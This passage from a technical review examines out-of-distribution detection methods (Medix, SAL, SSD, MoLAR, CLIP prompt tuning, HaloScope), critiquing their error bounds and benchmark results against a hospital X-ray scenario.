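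In *A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) replace SAL's singular vector with a median. Their method, Medix, uses the same reference gradient and predicted labels as SAL, then takes the median of each gradient entry across the pool to get a typical pool gradient. As Abbas and colleagues added more photographs of house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, this median gradient moved steadily away from the reference.

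Medix tries to reverse that movement by removing images. An ideal filter would examine every possible subset of the pool and keep the one whose median gradient is closest to the reference. Even a pool of 100 images has more than 10³⁰ subsets, so Medix uses a greedy shortcut:

1. Calculate the distance between the pool's median gradient and the reference gradient.
2. For each image, calculate how much the distance would fall without that image.
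3. Remove the $k$ images with the largest falls and add them to the candidates.
4. Repeat until the distance hardly changes or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The second stage is the same as SAL's.

A median is less sensitive to extreme values than an average. Suppose one gradient entry has a reference value of 0. Its values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for five known cases, and 8 and 9 for two viral cases. The average of the seven values is 2.4, but the median is 1.

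This robustness is a drawback in the greedy step. Removing the image at 9 lowers the median from 1 to 0.5, but so does removing the one at 8 or the one at 2. The median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, so on this entry alone Medix can't distinguish a known case at 2 from a viral case at 9. It has to combine many entries, because a viral case may be on the high side in most of the entries that outliers have shifted, while a known case is high in some and low in others.

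The hospital would also have trouble choosing $k$, the number of images to remove at once. Abbas and colleagues try values from 4,000 to 20,000 and choose the one with the best detection performance, which requires known outliers. A pool of 25,000 images with π = 10% contains only 2,500 outliers, so removing even 4,000 images would put at least 1,500 ID images among the candidates. SAL has no such minimum, because its threshold depends on the labelled images. Medix's filter is also slow, taking 75 to 91 minutes for about 15,000 images on an A100, a powerful graphics processor.

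### Medix's bounds

The 2026 revision of the paper proves bounds for the ideal filter, which keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images in the pool. The greedy procedure has no such guarantee, and Abbas and colleagues support it only with experiments. With probability at least 1 − δ, and if the pool is large enough, the share of ID images that the ideal filter removes satisfies

$$E_{\text{in}}\le\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{2s}{(1-\pi)^2},\qquad\text{where } s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

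The second term is a sampling error that disappears as the pool grows. The first is 0.11 when π is 10% and 1 when π is 50%, so at 50% the filter could remove every ID image and still satisfy the bound.

With 10% outliers, the bound looks more useful, but it has little to do with medians. The filter keeps the correct number of images, and any filter that does so must keep one outlier for each ID image it removes. It therefore can't remove more ID images than there are outliers. With 100 outliers and 900 ID images, that limit is 11% of the ID images. Removing 100 images at random would remove about 10% of the ID images.

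The bound on missed outliers does use the median:

$$E_{\text{out}}\le 2d\,e^{-(\Delta-\varepsilon)^2/(2\sigma^2)}+\frac{2s}{\pi^2}+\frac{1-\pi}{2\pi}$$

Here $d$ is the number of gradient entries, and σ measures how much each entry varies among outliers. Δ is the typical difference per entry between the average outlier gradient and the reference, and ε is the corresponding allowance for error in the median of the ID images. The last term is 4.5 at π = 10%, which makes the bound uninformative. The term falls below 1 only when π exceeds one third. Even at π = 50%, the filter could miss half of the outliers and still satisfy the bound.

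The first term is also small only when the separation is very large. With 2,048 gradient entries, Δ − ε has to be about five times σ for the term to fall below 1%. A disease that the classifier often mistakes for bacterial pneumonia is unlikely to produce gradients that distinct.

### Why Medix's gain over WOODS is smaller than SAL's

Abbas and colleagues report that Medix's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 1.32 percentage points lower than WOODS's, whereas SAL's is 5.92 points lower. They describe SAL as the only earlier work with a theoretical foundation for this kind of pool and copy its second stage, but none of their results tables includes SAL. The claim that Medix outperforms existing methods is therefore not based on a comparison with SAL, its closest competitor.

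The two gains also come from different pools. Medix's main experiments use π = 50%, while SAL's use 10%. However, an appendix to the SAL paper gives results for π = 50%, and its WOODS figures are identical to those in the Medix paper. This allows a comparison of FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at the same π:

| Outliers | WOODS | Medix | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| LSUN, resized | 1.24% | 0.83% | 0.01% |
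| LSUN, cropped | 0.48% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Textures | 9.95% | 8.02% | 5.64% |
| Places365 | 21.87% | 15.99% | 1.27% |
| Average | 6.74% | 5.03% | 1.40% |

The Medix paper reports an average of 5.42%, which gives its reported gain of 1.32 points, but its five results average 5.03%, so the gain should be 1.71 points. SAL's gain at this π is 5.34 points. The different pools thus explain only a small part of the gap between the two reported gains. Most of the gap comes from Places365, where Medix misses 16% of outliers and SAL misses about 1%.

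SAL has the lower miss rate in every row. The two sets of results come from separate papers, so small differences mean little, but the gap on Places365 is too large to dismiss. On CIFAR-10, Medix's average of 0.80% at π = 50% is close to SAL's 0.71% at π = 10%.

### Further tests of Medix

Abbas and colleagues also tested a simpler filter, which selected the pool images with the lowest classifier confidence, and trained the same kind of detector on them. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 35.4% for house numbers and 55.5% for textures, compared with 0.2% and 8.0% for Medix. They attribute the poor results to the many ID images among the candidates. Yet SAL did well even when nearly half of its candidates were ID images. The proportion of the ID data that the filter selects may matter more. SAL selected under 5%, and a filter that selects far more could teach the detector to flag common kinds of ID images.

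Results with larger networks are mixed. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a ResNet-50 network, Medix had an FPR95 of 4.1% on Places365, compared with 47.9% for WOODS. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as ID data, both methods were almost perfect on house numbers, but WOODS did better on textures, with an FPR95 of 5.4% compared with 7.5% for Medix.

To test detection of unseen outliers, Abbas and colleagues put random web photographs in the pool and tested on house numbers, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. FPR95 was 41.3% for Medix and 69.4% for WOODS, but their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.873 and 0.868. Medix was therefore better at the FPR95 threshold, but not much better at ranking images overall.

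The weakest evidence for the filter comes from a simulation with two-dimensional inputs. The known classes formed three clusters, and the outliers formed a fourth about 37 standard deviations from the nearest known cluster. The paper reports an error rate of 12.5%, which it describes in one place as the share of candidates that are ID and in another as the share of outliers missed. Either result is poor, because a simple distance threshold would separate these groups perfectly.

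Medix could fail with few labels, even though the number of labelled images doesn't appear in its bounds. The proofs assume that the gradients of ID images in the pool are centred on the reference gradient, which comes from the labelled images. With 250 labels, the network could fit those images almost perfectly while still making uncertain predictions on ID images in the pool. The median gradient could then differ from the reference even without any outliers, and Medix would remove ID images to close the gap. Its main experiments, like SAL's, used 25,000 labelled images.

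## What class labels contribute and what can replace them

SAL and Medix need a trained classifier before they can filter anything, and SAL's error bounds become uninformative with a few hundred labels. The hospital may have plenty of X-rays known to be ID, such as those taken before the virus existed, but few with a diagnosis. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares detectors trained with all class labels to detectors trained with none. Every training image was ID in both cases, so removing the class labels did not remove the information that each image was ID.

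### A graph of the ID data

Their theory represents the ID data as a graph. Each point is an altered copy of a training image, such as a crop, and the connection between two points has a weight. Without class labels, the weight is the probability of getting both copies from one randomly chosen image:

$$w_u(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x)\big]$$

Here $T(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that altering image $\bar x$ produces copy $x$. Class labels add connections between different images of the same class $c$:

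$$w_l(x,x')=\phi_u\,w_u(x,x')+\phi_l\sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\bar x\in c}\big[T(x\mid\bar x)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar x'\in c}\big[T(x'\mid\bar x')\big]$$

The constants $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ weight the two kinds of connection. Suppose the training set has two X-rays of bacterial pneumonia and two of tuberculosis, and each has two possible crops. Without labels, two crops of the same X-ray have a weight of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16, and crops of different X-rays have a weight of 0. If both constants are 1, labels add 1/16 to the weight of every pair of crops that show the same disease, which connects the X-rays of the two patients with bacterial pneumonia.

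The next step gives every point $k$ features so that the inner product of two points' features matches their normalised weight as closely as possible. A network can learn the same features through contrastive training similar to SimCLR. This training uses no outliers. An outlier's features depend on its similarity to the ID images, so a viral X-ray that resembles many bacterial ones gets features close to theirs.

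Du, Sun and Li then ask how well a straight boundary in feature space can separate outliers from ID data. In their example, the known classes are two cat breeds. A third breed has many connections to both, and features learned without labels mix all three together. Training with labels groups each known breed separately, which makes the third breed easier to separate. Dogs have few connections to the cats and are easy to separate with or without labels.

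### What the error bound predicts

Let $G$ be the amount by which labels reduce an upper bound on the separation error. In simplified form, the result is

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\Big[1+\lVert A_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\big(2N^2-\lVert A_{\text{in}}\rVert^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of ID points, $M$ is the number of outliers, and $C$ is a positive constant. $A_{\text{in}}$ contains the normalised connections among ID points without labels, $A_{\text{out}}$ contains those between outliers and ID points, and $q$ contains those between ID points and the labelled images of each class. Each squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. According to the bound, labels help most when outliers are close to the ID data, when ID points have few connections without labels, and when $q$ is large.

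The term in round brackets is always positive, so the bound implies that labels always help, even where they do harm. The bound also holds only for a small $\phi_l$, because the proof extrapolates from the rate of change at $\phi_l=0$. $\phi_l$ is the weight of the label connections, not the number of labels. The theory compares a fully labelled dataset with an unlabelled one, so it doesn't cover a hospital with 250 diagnoses.

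In a simulation with three known classes of 40 points each, labels cut the separation error for near outliers from 0.09 to 0. For far outliers, the error was 0 with or without labels. Evidence for the second condition is weaker. As training on CIFAR-100 increased from 40 to 240 passes, $\lVert A_{\text{in}}\rVert$ fell from 20,191 to 14,810 and the measured benefit of labels rose from 0.01 to 0.09. But if $N$ is at least 50,000, the size of the training set, the drop in $\lVert A_{\text{in}}\rVert$ raises the bound by only about 4%. Longer training probably improved the features in ways that the bound doesn't describe.

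### Near and far outliers

The main experiments trained a linear classifier on the learned features to separate ID data from outliers, so they required labelled outliers. When training and test outliers came from the same dataset, the results fitted the theory. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, class labels raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 for CIFAR-10 outliers, while images of house numbers were almost perfectly separable with or without the labels.

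The benefit of labels was less clear when the training outliers were random web photographs. Labels raised the AUROC by 0.12 on CIFAR-10 images and by 0.06 on far outliers, but they lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images, to 91.1%, and by an average of 7.4 points on far outliers.

An appendix reports a test closer to the hospital's situation. The test needs no labelled outliers because it scores each image by its distance to nearby ID images in feature space. The table gives the AUROC.

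| Outliers | CIFAR-10, no class labels | CIFAR-10, all class labels | CIFAR-100, no class labels | CIFAR-100, all class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.978 | 0.939 | 0.863 |
| Textures | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.617 | 0.811 |
| Places365 | 0.869 | 0.927 | 0.707 | 0.853 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.579 | 0.859 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.755 | 0.832 |
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 0.820 | 0.909 | 0.586 | 0.743 |

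Labels help in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often a lot. They help slightly more on near outliers than on far outliers on average, but when CIFAR-100 is the ID data, they help more on textures and resized LSUN than on near outliers. Far outliers are therefore not always easy to separate without labels, although they were in the simulation. In the remaining comparison, on house numbers, labels lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.863. One possible reason is that a network trained to tell classes apart discards details that don't help with that task, even if they would reveal an outlier.

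### Between no labels and all labels

In CIFAR-10 experiments, OpenMatch and AIOL detected seen outliers about as well with a few hundred training labels as with a few thousand, which suggests that extra class labels add little once a pool contains the outliers to be detected. But these outliers were easy to detect, since they were vehicles among animals for OpenMatch and web photographs for AIOL. Saito and colleagues' network without a pool improved with more labels, but each extra label also brought an extra training image, so the improvement isn't due to class labels alone.

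### SSD: self-supervised features

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) detects outliers without class labels. It trains a network on ID images with SimCLR's loss, which STEP also uses for pretraining, then scores each image by the Mahalanobis distance from its learned features to the average over all ID images. Dividing the ID images into several groups didn't improve the results. Correcting for covariance was important because the directions in which ID images vary most dominate ordinary distance but were the least useful for detecting outliers. SSD can estimate the covariance matrix far better than STEP because it has tens of thousands of ID images, while STEP has 250.

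The table compares SSD with a network trained on class labels in the usual way and with SSD+, which uses the labels in contrastive training to pull together images of the same class. All three use Mahalanobis distance. STL-10 has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 labelled training images.

| ID data | Outliers | SSD, no class labels | Ordinary supervised training | SSD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
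| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.829 | 0.988 | 0.812 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.840 | 0.924 |

SSD matches or beats ordinary supervised training in every row except textures. In the third row, however, Mahalanobis distance is a poor score for the supervised network. Using the classifier's confidence instead gave the supervised network an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.696 for SSD. Class labels therefore still help with these near outliers if the detector uses a suitable score.

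Labels also have to be detailed enough to help. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five or two groups, the supervised detectors became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, while SSD was unaffected. A hospital whose archive records only "healthy" or "ill" might do better to ignore those labels when training a detector.

A few labelled outliers can improve detection as much as many class labels. An extension of SSD subtracts an image's distance to known outliers from its distance to the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and 50 known outliers, five from each CIFAR-10 class, this raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.783. SSD+ needed 50,000 class labels and a classifier on top of its features to reach the same AUROC. Most of the extension's gain came from the shrunken covariance estimate described earlier. With 1,000 known outliers, the extension reached 0.894. If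 doctors confirm a few viral cases in this week's pool, using them to retrain the detector may be a better use of effort than diagnosing thousands of old X-rays.

Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 STL-10 training images also raised SSD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.947 to 0.994. STL-10's unlabelled images include other kinds of animals and vehicles, so they resemble a mixed pool. But the CIFAR-100 images had to be enlarged from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, and the resulting blur may have made them easier to detect.

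The hospital can't replace SSD's ID images with its pool, because outliers would distort the mean and covariance. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in known cases, and viral cases average 5 with the same spread. A typical viral case is 5 standard deviations from the ID mean. If the hospital instead calculates the mean and standard deviation from a pool with 10% viral cases, they become 0.5 and 1.8, so the same case is only 2.5 standard deviations away. The hospital could avoid this by training the features on the pool but calculating the mean and covariance from images it knows to be ID.

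### MoLAR: 40 labels and a pretrained network

Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, start from DINOv2, the pretrained network that SemiHOC also uses. Their method, MoLAR, leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small three-layer network on its features. To classify an image, MoLAR compares it with a few representative labelled images, called exemplars:

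$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in y} e^{z_x\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{z_x\cdot z_i/\tau}}$$

Here $z_x$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and τ is a temperature. The first sum covers the exemplars of class $y$, and the second covers all exemplars. All feature vectors have length 1, so $z_x\cdot z_i$ is the cosine similarity of $z_x$ and $z_i$. The outlier score is 1 minus the similarity between $x$ and its closest exemplar.

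Suppose bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs have one exemplar each, and τ is 0.1. An X-ray with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to these exemplars gets a probability of 0.84 for bacterial pneumonia and an outlier score of 0.2. An X-ray of viral pneumonia with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets the same probability, because the probability depends only on the differences between the similarities. Its outlier score is higher, at 0.5.

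The semi-supervised version, MoLAR-SS, has class labels only for the exemplars. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image, averages the model's predictions for them, sharpens the average and trains the model to predict the result for both copies. If the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Another term in the loss favours predictions that are spread about equally across the classes over many images.

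To choose exemplars, the method groups the training images by their DINOv2 features and picks the image closest to the centre of each group. A person then has to label only those images. The table compares MoLAR-SS with MoLAR trained on every label, and both use the same exemplars for the outlier score. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and the "DINOv2 alone" columns use DINOv2 features without further training.

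| ID data | Labels for MoLAR-SS | Near: DINOv2 alone | Near: MoLAR-SS | Near: all labels | Far: DINOv2 alone | Far: MoLAR-SS | Far: all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.883 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.892 | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| ImageNet-200 | 600 | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.967 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the labels from 50,000 to 40 lowers the AUROC on near outliers by only 0.013, and on ImageNet-200 the version with few labels does better. Classification accuracy with few labels is 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the two versions also use different training losses.

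The comparison is cleaner for DINOv2 alone, because only the number of reference images changes. These images need membership labels but no class labels. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 reference images to all 50,000 raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.958 on near outliers and from 0.947 to 0.981 on far ones. On CIFAR-100, going from 400 to 50,000 raised it from 0.883 to 0.899 on near outliers and from 0.892 to 0.922 on far ones. On ImageNet-200, the full set did worse than 600 exemplars, perhaps because unusual ID images in a large set lie close to outliers. The small sets were chosen to be representative, so 40 random X-rays would probably do worse.

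The 0.958 on CIFAR-10 is higher than any trained method's score on those near outliers. Training on class labels can damage good features. CIDER, an earlier method that pulls each class into a tight cluster, lowered DINOv2's AUROC on near outliers from 0.899 to 0.765 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and every label available.

These experiments don't show how well MoLAR-SS would work on the hospital's pool, because their unlabelled training images were all ID. Sharpening would push viral X-rays towards known diseases, as FixMatch does, and the class-balancing term assumes that known diseases are equally common. But the choice of exemplars might help. If viral cases form their own group, the method would pick one as an exemplar, and a doctor might discover the new disease while labelling that X-ray.

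DINOv2 may also have learned from the "outliers" in these tests. Mannix and Bondell note that its pretraining data include some of the benchmark datasets, and that MoLAR improved on DINOv2 mainly for datasets outside the pretraining data. They warn that such networks can perform poorly on images very different from their pretraining data, and that MoLAR probably would too. Chest X-rays could be that different, so 40 labels may not work as well in the hospital.

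### Vision-language models with a few labels per class

Vision-language models such as CLIP can replace some class labels with class names. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025). It converts images and texts into comparable features. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". An image that matches none of the prompts well is a likely outlier, so a basic detector needs no labelled images.

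A few labelled images per class can improve the prompts. *FA* (2025) describes a standard method that replaces the words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors and trains them to classify the labelled images correctly. This changes far fewer parameters than training a whole network, so a few examples may be enough.

However, better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes the weak detection of many tuned prompts to training only for accuracy on ID classes. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that tuned models are much worse at detecting outliers when the ID images come from classes or styles absent from tuning, and suggests that tuning erases part of what CLIP had learned.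 *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to prevent this loss by carrying over knowledge from the original model. For the hospital, prompts tuned on X-rays from one scanner might work poorly on those from another.

This few-shot approach relies on ID examples and pretraining, so it doesn't use the outliers in the hospital's weekly images. Overlap with the pretraining data is also a bigger concern than with DINOv2, because CLIP may have been trained on both pictures of an "unknown" class and its name. In a benchmark where dogs are ID and horses are outliers, horses are missing from the prompts but not from CLIP's training data. Such a benchmark is a fair test for a hospital that wants to detect a documented disease missing from its own records. It is a weaker test of detecting a disease that emerged after CLIP's training, because CLIP could not have learned from captioned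 images of that disease.

### Separating true from false statements

*HaloScope* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. It starts with a language model's answers to questions, an unlabelled mixture of truthful and false answers. It uses patterns in the model's internal features to estimate which answers are false, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups, much as SAL trains on its candidate outliers. The method performed well on several question-answering datasets and language models. But a false answer needn't belong to an unknown class. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has a familiar subject and form, while a true statement about an obscure town may look much less familiar. HaloScope therefore has to find features related to truth, whereas an OOD detector has to detect inputs that differ from known classes. *HaloScope* leaves open how to train a classifier that still works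 when new answers are distributed differently from the unlabelled ones, a problem that pool-based OOD detectors share.
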